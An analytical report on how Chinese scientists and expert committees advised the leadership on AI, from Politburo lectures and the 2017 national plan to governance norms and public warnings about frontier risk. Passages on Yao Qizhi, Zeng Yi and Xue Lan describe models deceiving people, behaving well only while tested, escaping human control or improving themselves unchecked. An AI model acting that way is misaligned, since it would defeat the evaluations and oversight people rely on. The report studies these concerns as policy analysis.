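On 31 October 2018, Gao Wen lectured on the state of AI and its likely development. The readout, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), records only that he explained the issue and gave "his opinions and suggestions". Xi's remarks were mostly about growth and command of core technologies, with a short passage on preventing risks.

The State Council had issued its national AI plan in July 2017, fifteen months before the lecture, and Gao already sat on the expert committee that the government had formed to help carry it out. He was therefore explaining a policy that the leaders had already adopted, though he may have changed some of its details.

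An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI. The Party chose him in 2018, so the paper cannot be the reason, and it is weak evidence of what he said then.

### Zheng Nanning in 2025

The next session on AI came six and a half years later, on 25 April 2025. Zheng Nanning spoke about the "development and supervision" of AI and, according to the readout, "put forth suggestions for work". The ChinaTalk contributor suspects that the Chinese company DeepSeek prompted the session, since its models drew worldwide attention in January and a lecture takes about three months to prepare.

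Zheng has worked in AI for four decades. In 1986 he and his former supervisor founded an institute for AI and robotics at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* calls it the first dedicated AI research institution in China. He specialises in computer vision, started a national contest for driverless vehicles and served as a chief scientist in the 863 Programme. He also led the creation of one of the country's first undergraduate AI courses.

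What he told the Politburo can only be inferred from his earlier statements, several of which the ChinaTalk contributor collects. In 2016 he said that China should pursue basic research and practical applications together, "grabbing with both hands". He has also complained that pressure for quick results leads researchers to choose less ambitious projects. In a 2023 talk he discussed machine perception, robustness, and "embodied intelligence", AI that acts in the physical world through robots or vehicles. He very probably raised basic research, industrial uses and the training of young scientists in April 2025, since he had spent his career on them and the government wanted all three.

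Zheng probably also discussed the dangers of AI, because the session's title included supervision. He has called AI a double-edged sword and warned that past technologies had been used to "stymie societal development and even cause disasters for humanity". He wanted philosophers, lawyers and other scholars of the humanities to help deal with the risks. He also asked scientists to avoid hype and to stop belittling each new advance.

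He is less likely to have dwelt on loss of control. From 2016 to at least 2021 he described three great challenges for AI: getting machines to learn without teachers, to understand the world as people do, and to acquire self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. Someone who mainly feared that machines would escape human control would be unlikely to list self-awareness as a goal without a warning. However, most of these statements date from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after which some scientists changed their minds about how close such machines were. A ministry's research team may also have written much of the lecture.

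### Yu Xiaohui in 2026

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "industries of the future", which include nuclear fusion, quantum computing, biomanufacturing and AI-guided robots. The speaker was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, according to the translated readout in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). The official English summary, Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), does not mention him.

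Despite its name, Yu's academy is a research institute under the industry ministry and has no connection to CAS or the CAE. His lecture is one of many that Xi has heard from people inside the state. In the full speech, Xi's phrase about technology running out of control applied to future industries in general, so it is not clear that Xi or Yu was thinking mainly of AI.

### Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature

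Tan Tieniu's lecture of October 2018 is the best surviving guide to what senior officials heard about AI at the time. Tan, a computer vision specialist, was then deputy secretary-general of CAS. He and Gao lectured in the same month to different audiences of senior people, mostly non-specialists, and both had to explain the same national plan.

In *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, Tan (2018) begins with Xi's statements on AI and then divides opinion about the technology into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp", which regards AI as more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He takes neither side at this point, but he mentions a report by 14 Western institutions on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI.

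He then gives a long history of the field and draws lessons from it for planners. He says periods of enthusiasm ended in disappointment because researchers set unrealistic goals, so China should set goals in reasonable stages. He distinguishes specialised AI, which already beat people at Go and at some kinds of image recognition, from general AI, which was "still in its starting phase". He describes existing systems as having IQ but no emotional intelligence, and as weak at abstraction and reasoning.

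This view of the technology largely determines how he treats loss of control. He lists the fear that robots will run the world and enslave people within three decades as a popular misconception, and he warns that such misconceptions would harm the development of AI. In 2018, many leading researchers in the West would have agreed with him about the state of the technology.

The risks he takes seriously are legal and social. They include privacy, bias, ownership of AI-created works, traffic rules for driverless cars, and whether a machine could count as a legal person, which Saudi Arabia had raised by granting a robot citizenship. He also warns of a financial bubble, because local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into AI after the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016. He treats AI weapons as an area of competition between military powers and does not discuss what might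 happen if one failed.

Tan reports that China published more AI papers than any other country but ranked 34th in how often other researchers cited them, after adjustment for field. By his count, the United States had produced 1,325 high-quality papers on a set of advanced topics and China 248. The United States also had more than 850,000 AI professionals to China's 50,000 or so, and no Chinese company was among the world's top ten makers of AI chips. Tan calls the recent American ban on sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, a disaster that China must not let happen again. His remedy is an "independent and controllable" system of chips, software and basic theory.

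He ends with eight recommendations:

1. Set realistic goals.
2. Strengthen original research.
3. Build an independent technological base.
4. Coordinate companies, universities, government and the military.
5. Train more people.
6. Share Chinese AI with poorer countries.
7. Write laws and regulations.
8. Study the social effects.

Only the last two are mainly about risk. Even in those, he argues for regulation partly because a lack of it could become "a major constraint" on innovation, and for social research partly because it would calm the public's "panic towards AI".

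By a rough word count of the English translation, about an eighth of the lecture concerns risk and regulation, even counting the warnings about hype and mistaken fears. Between a quarter and a third concerns foreign rivals, China's weaknesses and how to overcome them. Loss of control takes up around one per cent, including the passage dismissing it. Most of the rest is history, technical explanation and forecasts of economic benefit. Another reader might classify some paragraphs differently, but competition would still receive at least twice as much space as risk.

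Tan also had an institutional interest in his advice. His second recommendation includes a new centre for basic AI research built to the highest international standards, and CAS, where he was a senior official, would have been an obvious place to put it.

### Sun Ninghui's lecture in 2024

Sun Ninghui, an expert on computer systems at a CAS institute, spoke to the same committee on 26 April 2024, about 17 months after ChatGPT appeared. He devoted a section of his talk to security risks: fake videos of politicians, false news, voice-cloning fraud and pornographic images of celebrities, according to a translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. He also objected that large models make factual errors, lean towards Western values, are easy to manipulate and may pass Chinese data to the United States. The section did not mention loss of control or the use of AI to design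 weapons.

Sun then described four difficulties in competing with the United States. He thought China trailed in talent, algorithms, data and computing power and would for a long time. American rules kept the best chips out of the country, and Chinese chips were two or three generations behind. Developers depended on software from the American chip company Nvidia, and adapting AI to ordinary industries was expensive. The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership’s In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China’s AI Strategy* (2024) reports that he considered staying compatible with American-led systems or building a closed Chinese system, but preferred to develop open-source technology with other countries.

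He also asked the legislators to speed up an AI law with rules on disclosure, audits and legal responsibility. According to Geopolitechs, the legislators were moving cautiously because the leadership cared most about reviving the economy. This is one of the few places in either lecture where a scientist seems to have wanted more than the leaders were ready to give. His reason was safety, mainly the safety of information.

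The two lectures suggest that academicians who spoke to senior officials on the record treated AI risk as a matter of law, social order and content. The lectures may be a poor guide to what others say in private, because someone approved these texts for publication, and a lecturer who expects publication has reason to leave out anything alarming.

### Xi's letter to Andrew Yao

In June 2024 Xi replied to a letter from Yao, who had left the United States twenty years earlier to teach at Tsinghua. Xi praised Yao's teaching and research since then and encouraged him to keep training talented people and to contribute to China's self-reliance in science and technology. He did not mention AI risk in the reply.

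Some observers have still connected the letter with AI safety, because Yao is among the most prominent Chinese scientists to warn about AI's risks. The ChinaTalk contributor cites the letter as a sign that Xi's chosen experts resemble Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two AI pioneers who fear its dangers, more than Yann LeCun, who plays them down. But whatever Xi thought about AI, he had ample reason to honour a Turing Award winner who gave up a career in America.

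The letter does support the narrower conclusion that other scientists could reasonably expect to warn about the dangers of advanced AI without losing Xi's favour. Yao had already signed international statements on those dangers, and Xi still praised him in public.

### The problem of selection

The ChinaTalk contributor finds it hopeful that both experts who had briefed the Politburo on AI had spoken about its risks, but the evidence for this optimism is weak. Gao's paper came three years after his lecture. Zheng's double-edged sword metaphor is common in China, and Tan used it twice in a lecture that dismissed the idea of robots ruling the world.

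The organisers may not have chosen either man for his views on risk. If they wanted an academician, as they did for the other new technologies, they had few candidates with first-hand knowledge of AI. Gao and Zheng were both senior, trusted and experienced in national programmes. The same contributor also argues that the Party picks lecturers to deliver "exactly what Xi expects", and Zheng's interest in robotics, applications and training closely fits the government's priorities. If that is right, agreement between a lecturer and Xi is not evidence that the lecture persuaded anyone.

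The timing also makes it unlikely that Zheng was the source of the idea of AI monitoring and early warning, which Xi first raised in April 2025. In July 2024, nine months before Zheng's lecture, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee had called for a system to supervise AI safety. In February 2025, the new safety association, CnAISDA, circulated plans in Paris that included early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks. Zheng could still have strengthened the case for the idea or suggested how to carry it out.

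A session can still affect policy. In 2021 the industry ministry's guidance on blockchain quoted Xi's remarks from the 2019 session on that technology. But the ministry was following Xi, and it is impossible to tell how much of his remarks came from the lecturer.

Private contact would give a scientist a better chance to change a leader's mind, but it leaves almost no public record. Xue Lan has lectured at three study sessions, none of them about AI. One, during the SARS epidemic of 2003, was on science and technology, and another, in 2019, was on emergency management. He may still have had more opportunity to talk to the leaders about AI than Gao or Zheng had in a single rehearsed afternoon session.

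## Expert committees and the national AI plans

China's AI plans record scientists' advice in more detail than any readout of a lecture. In 2016 the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE) began a study called "AI 2.0" under Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former executive vice-president of the academy. The State Council adopted the study's main technical ideas in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, and Pan then chaired a committee that advised the government on carrying out the plan. A second committee, under the policy scholar Xue Lan, wrote principles for AI in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. These documents show which ideas became official, but seldom who proposed them or whether a top leader read them.

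### The "AI 2.0" study

Official interest in AI was already growing when the study began. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In May the government issued the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (available in English from CSET), which aimed to support entrepreneurs and find new sources of economic growth.

On 1 September 2016 the CAE held the founding meeting of an expert group for AI 2.0. The science ministry had commissioned the academy to draft a strategy for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a news item about one of the members. So the goal was part of the commission, and the scientists' task was to work out how to reach it. The item also reports that "the governor of China" had approved the idea, an awkward translation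 that presumably refers to a senior leader. Academicians may have suggested the project to that leader first, as the four scientists did in 1986, but this is unclear from the item.

Pan set out the group's thinking that December in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), published in the CAE's journal. He blames the field's past failures on a poor fit with the information available at the time. Japan spent 850 million dollars on an intelligent computer between 1982 and 1992 without a breakthrough. The American project Cyc tried to enter all of human common sense by hand, but search engines and big data overtook it. Pan concludes that the information environment and the demands of society drive AI more strongly than research does. By 2016 phones and sensors were supplying data on a new scale, and cities, hospitals and factories wanted uses for it. He therefore proposes that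 AI move from imitating the human mind to combining people, machines and networks, and recommends five lines of research.

| Pan's research direction | What he meant by it | Name in the 2017 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data-based intelligence | Turning data into knowledge, and knowledge into decisions | Big data intelligence |
| Internet crowd intelligence | Large groups solving problems together online, as on Wikipedia | Swarm intelligence |
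| Cross-media intelligence | Learning from text, images, sound and video together | Cross-medium intelligence |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | People and machines working as one system, as in robot-assisted surgery | Hybrid enhanced intelligence |
| Autonomous-intelligent systems | Driverless vehicles and automated factories, in preference to humanlike robots | Autonomous intelligence systems |

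Pan wrote almost nothing about danger in the paper. He mentioned that famous scientists had warned that AI could end the human race, but did not discuss whether they were right. He thought machines could surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within 60 years. Anyone who accepted that forecast could reasonably leave loss of control out of a plan that ended in 2030. He did suggest that scientists and think tanks from different countries cooperate on the "appropriate development" of AI, but he did not explain what kind of development would be inappropriate.

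A journal issue that Pan edited the following month had the same emphasis. *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2017) introduces five research papers and six surveys, which cover big data, crowds, cross-media reasoning, perception, unmanned systems and manufacturing. None of the eleven is about safety or ethics. The academy's full study may have gone further, but if its leaders thought frontier risk was urgent, these publications gave foreign and Chinese readers little sign of it.

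### From the study to the State Council's plan

The government completed its plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July, less than eleven months after the expert group first met. All five of Pan's directions appear in it, both as goals for 2020 and as the core of a new national research project. The 2020 draft call for proposals under that project, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, still lists the same five. For at least three years, categories drawn up by academicians shaped what researchers could ask the state to fund.

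The plan also contains a lot that is not in Pan's paper, such as output targets, tax breaks, military uses and AI for courts. Officials probably added much of this. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, argue in their commentary *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* that the science ministry was losing influence and saw AI as a way to stay relevant. They point out that the plan links AI to almost every other programme the science bureaucracy ran. They also think some phrases were included only to satisfy rival departments, because a document of this kind needs consensus.

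Many of the scientists who later described the plan in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* had taken part in different stages of it, according to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China’s New Generation of AI* (2020). Pan was one of them. But taking part could mean anything from drafting a chapter to attending one meeting.

Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that AlphaGo's victories over Asian players had also contributed to the plan's ambition, according to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*. The match against Lee Sedol came before the commission and could well have prompted it. The defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 came too late to explain the goal for 2030, which was already in the 2016 commission, but it may have sped up the plan.

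The academicians' influence is therefore clearest in the choice of technologies, which was a mixed success. Combining text, images and sound is now a standard ability of advanced models, as Pan hoped, but neither his paper nor the plan singled out large general-purpose language models. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains that Chinese leaders at the time understood AI through particular uses such as face and speech recognition, and that ChatGPT later showed them how far China had fallen behind. Few scientists anywhere had predicted the importance of these models in 2016, but the omission shows that leaders can follow expert advice closely and still miss the most important development in a field.

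### Competition and risk in the 2017 plan

Both ways of talking about AI appear in the plan, and each has its own set of targets. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives them for three dates:

| Year | Position in technology | Size of core AI industry | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | First norms and regulations in some areas |
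| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The plan makes the competitive case first and at far greater length. It presents AI as a "new focus of international competition" in which China must gain a first-mover advantage to protect its security. It also acknowledges that China, though second in the world for AI papers and patents, lacked major original results, high-end chips and enough leading researchers. Tan Tieniu made nearly the same points in his lecture to the legislature fifteen months later, so the lecture partly restated policy.

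The plan's passages on risk are short but more concrete than the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable". The main dangers it lists are lost jobs, damage to privacy, challenges to law and social ethics, and trouble in international relations. The government was to make designers and users of AI accountable, supervise systems from design to use, build a platform for testing them, and prepare for emergencies. It was also to work with other countries to study common problems such as "robot alienation". The plan does not define this phrase, but it may refer to machines that turn against their makers. If so, it is the closest the plan comes to discussing loss of control.

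The 2017 plan also called for an early-warning mechanism for AI security, nearly eight years before Xi raised the idea at Zheng Nanning's study session. However, the plan's passage on this is mainly about national security and secrets and does not mention catastrophic accidents.

Most of these safeguards serve development. Under the section on law, rules should "promote the development of AI", and safety regulations for driverless cars and service robots should let companies introduce them quickly. The day after the plan's release, Wang Zhigang, then a vice-minister of science and the ministry's Party secretary, struck the same balance in an interview with Xinhua. He called AI a double-edged sword and promised research on regulation, supervision of companies, and retraining and social insurance for workers, but he spent the rest of the interview on gaining the initiative, catching up and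 putting the plan into effect.

It is unclear who wrote the passages on risk. Pan published little on the subject, so the passages probably came from officials or other advisers, perhaps scholars of law and policy. If so, most of the caution came from people other than the leading computer scientists, who supplied the research agenda. Academicians may instead have raised the dangers in closed meetings and left them out of their papers, which no published document rules out.

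### The strategic advisory committee

The plan ordered an AI Strategy Advisory Committee to be set up to study long-term questions and assess major policy decisions. The science ministry announced the committee on 15 November 2017. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists 27 members. Pan was the head, and 16 of the others were also academicians, including Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning. Xue Lan was one of the few members from outside science and industry. Gao and Zheng are the two academicians who have lectured the Politburo on AI, which makes the committee a better guide to whom the leadership trusts than the academies' membership rolls.

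It is much harder to find out what the committee did. One member, Min Wanli, told a Chinese newspaper that its job was to give the government professional and strategic guidance, particularly on the AI industry. CSET found Chinese press reports of only one event after the launch that the whole committee attended, a work conference in February 2019. It was hosted by an office that represented 15 ministries and commissions and was responsible for carrying out the plan. Members may have met in smaller groups or sent in written advice, but the committee has no known public record of recommendations. The membership list shows who had access to the ministry, but not whether they asked for faster development or more caution.

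In 2018 the education ministry set up a second expert group, to advise universities on AI, with Pan as chief and Gao as a deputy. CSET's annotated list has 19 names in its advisory section, and five of them also sat on the science ministry's committee. When the two ministries received similar advice, it may therefore have come from the same few people. The education ministry's group also included employees of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the American company Microsoft.

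Several committee members stood to gain from the policies they advised on. At the meeting that launched the committee, the ministry also chose Baidu to build a national AI platform for self-driving, Alibaba for smart cities and Tencent for medical images, according to *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan* by USITO, an American technology trade group. Each of the three companies had an executive on the committee. Baidu's was its chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, who also headed a national engineering laboratory for deep learning.

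The academicians had similar interests. Gao became head of the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory, and the plan promised support for research bases and supercomputing. Cross-media computing, one of the five national priorities, was a speciality of Pan and his collaborators. In his paper, Pan credits "Chinese scientists" with the concept, citing a 2008 article that he co-wrote. One of his co-authors on that article, Wu Fei of Zhejiang University, later headed the working section of the education ministry's group.

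In the published record of these committees, no member recommended spending less on his own field or delaying its use until it was safer. Members' stake in the field does not make their advice wrong, and a government that excluded everyone with such a stake would have had few AI experts left.

### The governance committee's principles and norms

The science ministry set up the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee in 2019 to work on rules and ethics. Xue Lan led it, and Zeng Yi was a member. Unlike Pan's committee, which had a different task, it published what it wrote.

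Its first document, the *Governance Principles for the New Generation of AI* of June 2019, sets out eight principles under the heading of responsible AI:

1. Harmony and friendliness
2. Fairness and justice
3. Inclusion and sharing
4. Respect for privacy
5. Safety and controllability
6. Shared responsibility
7. Open cooperation
8. Agile governance

Most of these resemble the principles that companies and governments abroad were issuing at the time. The last is more unusual because it calls for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced future AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society. Only three years earlier, Pan's paper had put machines with superior general intelligence at least 60 years away. The principle does not name loss of control, but it allows for the possibility that future systems will bring dangers that present ones do not.

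*Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) surveys the Chinese work of this period and the research problems it raised, with privacy, safety and fairness among its main subjects. Huang Tiejun and Gong Ke also belonged to the education ministry's expert group, so by then some of the scientists advising on AI's expansion were also working on how to restrain it.

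The committee went further in its *Ethical Norms for the New Generation of AI* of September 2021, which contain six basic norms and more detailed requirements for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. Under one of the six, people should keep full power to make their own decisions, and AI should always remain under human control. People should be able to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction with a system or stop the system from running at any time.

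Read literally, this norm forbids loss of control in the sense used in debates about frontier AI. But its other examples, such as being able to turn down an automated service, are closer to consumer rights. The norms include no test for whether a system is controllable, no guidance for a laboratory whose system fails one, and no penalties. A company could therefore endorse them without changing how it trains its models.

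The principles and norms are still better evidence of what scientists think than the 2017 plan is, because a known group of experts wrote them. Xue and Zeng have both warned publicly about AI's dangers, so the clause on human control probably reflects a real concern within the committee, and the ministry evidently did not object to it. The norms cannot show what the top leadership thinks. Senior leaders at least approved the 2017 plan, since the State Council issued it in its own name, but the principles and norms came from an expert committee under one ministry, and a member of the Politburo may never have seen them.

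### Since 2023

By the time the committee published its norms, the science ministry, to which the advisory committees had been attached, was no longer the main authority on AI. According to Singer and Sheehan, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took the lead from 2020. Its main concern was the Party's control over information. It wrote binding rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images and video, while the science ministry became "clearly secondary". The reorganisation of 2023 then placed the ministry under the Party's new science commission.

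Experts continued to influence policy, but in the best documented case they made the rules looser. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. They required developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied in private. The final version, published in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. By then the leadership had decided that China needed to catch up with American companies, so the scholars were arguing for a direction it already favoured.

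The episode is little guide to scholars' views on frontier risk, because the rules mainly covered content and a scholar could oppose them while still fearing loss of control. It does show that experts can affect the details of regulation by arguing publicly, without a seat on a national committee. This kind of advice is also easier to trace than most, since anyone can compare the draft, the scholars' articles and the final text.

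It is uncertain whether either of the older committees still functions. Xue's 2026 biography still lists him as director of the governance committee, which suggests that it has not been dissolved. But he could keep the title even if the committee no longer met, and its best-known documents date from 2019 and 2021. A cybersecurity standards committee, rather than Xue's, produced the national AI safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025. The evidence that Pan's committee is active is even weaker. The education ministry's expert group had a fixed term that ended in December 2020.

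Scientists' part in the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 is just as unclear. Five-year plans start with the Party's Central Committee, not the science ministry. The committee adopts recommendations, which were drafted in 2025 by a group that Xi led. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning agency, then turns them into a detailed plan. Singer and Sheehan report that the Party gave this agency a larger role in AI policy after 2022. Its officials deal with growth and industry, so scientists who advise them are likely to face questions about chips, electricity and adoption more often than about controlling AI.

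Pan, Gao and Xue would all have been natural people to consult on the plan's AI sections, as would the founders of successful AI companies, whom the leadership began inviting to high-level meetings after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. But no equivalent of the 2016 commission connects a named group of scientists with the text, so the new plan is evidence of what the leadership wants from AI but cannot be treated as any academician's advice.

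## Public warnings about frontier risk

The lectures and plans that reached China's leaders mentioned loss of control briefly or not at all. Some of the same advisers have gone much further in public. Andrew Yao has called AI a new species that may become more powerful than people, and Xue Lan has named loss of control as AI's most worrying risk. Speeches and signed statements are the best available evidence of what these scientists believe, because each is attributed to a named person, but they do not show whether anyone repeated the warnings to the Politburo.

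### Andrew Yao

In July 2024, a few weeks after Xi praised him in a letter, Yao spoke at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that Premier Li Qiang opened that year. According to the journalist Zhang (2024), Yao described three kinds of risk: AI makes existing security problems worse, it changes society in ways nobody can foresee, and it may threaten human survival. As a computer scientist, he was most concerned about security and survival. He said that humans had created a new species that might become much more powerful than they were, and that living alongside it would be a major challenge.

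Sun (2024) reports in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* that Yao also linked the danger to computing power. Computers can now solve many problems that used to be out of reach, and he found this frightening for the same reason that others find it exciting.

In June 2025 Yao was more specific: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that opposes the race to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every respect). The memo includes only encouraging statements, so it is a poor guide to Chinese opinion as a whole, but Yao's remark fits what he has said elsewhere. Deception matters because developers rely on tests, and a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well until its release.

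A month later, Yao told Jin that AGI was arriving faster than expected (Jin 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He said this made safety more pressing because AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantees.

The contrast comes from the theory of computation, the field in which Yao won his Turing Award. Researchers there define exactly what an algorithm should do and then prove that it does it. A proof that a sorting method works covers every possible list of numbers, including lists nobody has tried. Large AI models have no such proof, because nobody has an exact definition of "safe" for a system that will answer any question, and nobody wrote the steps the model follows. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the output scored well. Developers can test the model on many inputs, but they can't be certain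 how it will behave on the rest.

Zeng Yi has suggested that a complete guarantee may be impossible even in principle. He cites 1930s proofs by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that mathematics has such limits. Turing showed that no single procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. But these results do not rule out proofs about particular programs, as the sorting example shows. Yao makes the more modest point that nobody has such a proof for today's models, which is harder to dispute.

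Yao is more cautious about saying whether people will lose control of AI. In the July interview, he attributed to "several experts" the idea that AGI might be too clever to control. He also had an institutional interest in the subject, since he heads a research institute in Shanghai and recommended the city as a world centre for AI safety governance.

He has continued this work in 2026, mostly through joint projects. In April he signed an international statement in London. He also joined the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), along with Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All of them took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their institutions.

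### Zhang Ya-Qin and Gao Wen

Zhang Ya-Qin and Gao Wen both spoke about AGI at a forum during the 2024 Shanghai conference. The host, Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a summary. Zhang's list of dangers included misuse, loss of control, AI in robots and vehicles, and existential risk from AGI. He proposed five safeguards:

1. Regulate AI systems in tiers.
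2. Develop ways to identify AI-generated content.
3. Spend 10 per cent of AI research and development on safety.
4. Set clear red lines for developing and using AI.
5. Improve communication between countries.

Nine months earlier, Zhang had signed a statement near Oxford asking leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. He may have thought Chinese companies would accept no more than 10 per cent, and as a former president of Baidu he was well placed to judge. Either figure would have been a large increase. Zhou Bowen said at the same conference that only 1 per cent of the world's AI resources went to safety or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

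Zhang sounded more optimistic in 2026. According to the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, he told a Chinese business channel that people might work only two days a week in about ten years, with no loss of pay, and that robots could outnumber humans by around 2035. He compared AI to the steam engine. The conference's account mentions governance and ethics but none of the catastrophic risks he listed in 2024. His concerns that year had included embodied AI, which covers the robots he now looks forward to.

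The two positions are compatible, because a technology able to replace most human work could also be very dangerous. But any single interview would give a misleading impression of Zhang's views, and the same is probably true of colleagues who have spoken about AI only once or twice.

Gao's speech is important because he is one of the two academicians who have lectured the Politburo on AI. He divided the risks of AGI into technical faults in the systems, dangers that grow as the technology advances, and ethical problems from proper use and misuse. He wanted interpretable models, control over the values they express, technical standards and international cooperation. The speech is better evidence of his views than the 2021 paper he co-wrote, since he gave it alone and after ChatGPT had appeared, but it came almost six years after his Politburo lecture.

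### Zeng Yi, Wu Hequan and two reasons for control

Zeng Yi has the longest public record of warnings. According to MIRI, he told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. The same year, he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. He also signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

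In October 2025 another open letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support, according to the online guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Zeng later described himself as one of the people who had raised the statement. He is the only one of these advisers who can confidently be counted as a supporter. Signing earlier warnings about loss of control does not imply support for a ban, so Yao, Zhang and Xue should not be assumed to support this one.

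A few months later People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, interviewed Zeng about superintelligence. In English excerpts published by China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argues that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify them. The usual way to teach models human values is to have people rate their answers, then train the models to give more of the kinds rated highly. Zeng expects this method to fail with a superintelligence. He thinks many of its thoughts and actions would be incomprehensible to humans, who therefore could not usefully rate them.

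His remedy is for AI to develop its own empathy, moral intuition and altruism, so that it no longer depends on external rules. He also says it is better to "slow down a bit", and asks developers not to weaken safeguards for the sake of performance and countries with advanced AI to prevent reckless development.

Wu Hequan, a telecommunications engineer and CAE academician, has a more practical reason for keeping people in charge. He is concerned about AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), he describes large models as systems that calculate the most probable output, have no real perception of the physical world, make things up, and struggle with practical work in industry. These errors matter more in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent may act on a false answer rather than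 only mislead one reader.

Wu's argument is based on the weaknesses of present AI systems, whereas Zeng is mainly concerned with how powerful future systems could become. An official could fully accept Wu's argument and require a person to approve an agent's decisions, yet still see no reason to slow the development of more capable models. Headlines about "human control" are therefore weak evidence of how many academicians fear superintelligence.

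### Xue Lan and the Washington panel

On 29 April 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion on Capitol Hill about existential risk from AI. Zeng and Xue joined by video from China. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal.

Sanders asked whether experts who warned of human extinction were exaggerating. Zeng agreed with the warnings. In *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, a recording of the event, he said that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe, or a practical way to do it. But he disagreed with Krueger's bleak view of where powerful AI would lead. Zeng called AI a mirror of humanity. His institute had sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each, and he took this to mean that models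 learn bad behaviour from human data. He said he was not against powerful AI, and he hoped that people and a "super-altruistic" AI could improve each other.

Xue was more diplomatic. Sanders did not ask him whether the danger was real, and he did not offer an opinion in the three answers that Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) transcribes. He said that international efforts were fragmented and not effective enough because of uncertainty about the risks, the slowness of governments compared with technology, and geopolitics. He called the idea of an AI race between China and the United States inaccurate and suggested that the two countries work together on safety standards and emergency plans. Within China, he favoured avoiding heavy penalties where a nudge might work, unless the public interest was in clear danger.

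Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that all four experts agreed that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome and that current assessments might underestimate the risk. Xue's own answers do not go that far, but the university evidently saw no political problem in associating its professor with this view.

He expressed it himself in July, when People's Daily interviewed him around the time of the World AI Conference. The newspaper published the interview at the end of the month, and the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) translated it. He divided AI risk into misuse, loss of control and effects on society, and called loss of control "the most concerning". He said humanity must keep ultimate control over AI systems, even if people come to think of AI as a partner. He was especially worried that AI might begin to improve itself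 continuously without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it would become, and he said that stage "must be avoided".

His emphasis was very different at the Shanghai conference in July 2024, where he said that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets in the UN's development goals and might harm progress on 59, through problems such as poor data security and discrimination by algorithms. He may have become more worried since then. But he had signed a statement about loss of control four months before that conference, so he may only have been speaking on a different subject.

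In 2026, Xue said that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for a pause, but he did not recommend one. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he talked about the danger of AI self-improvement instead.

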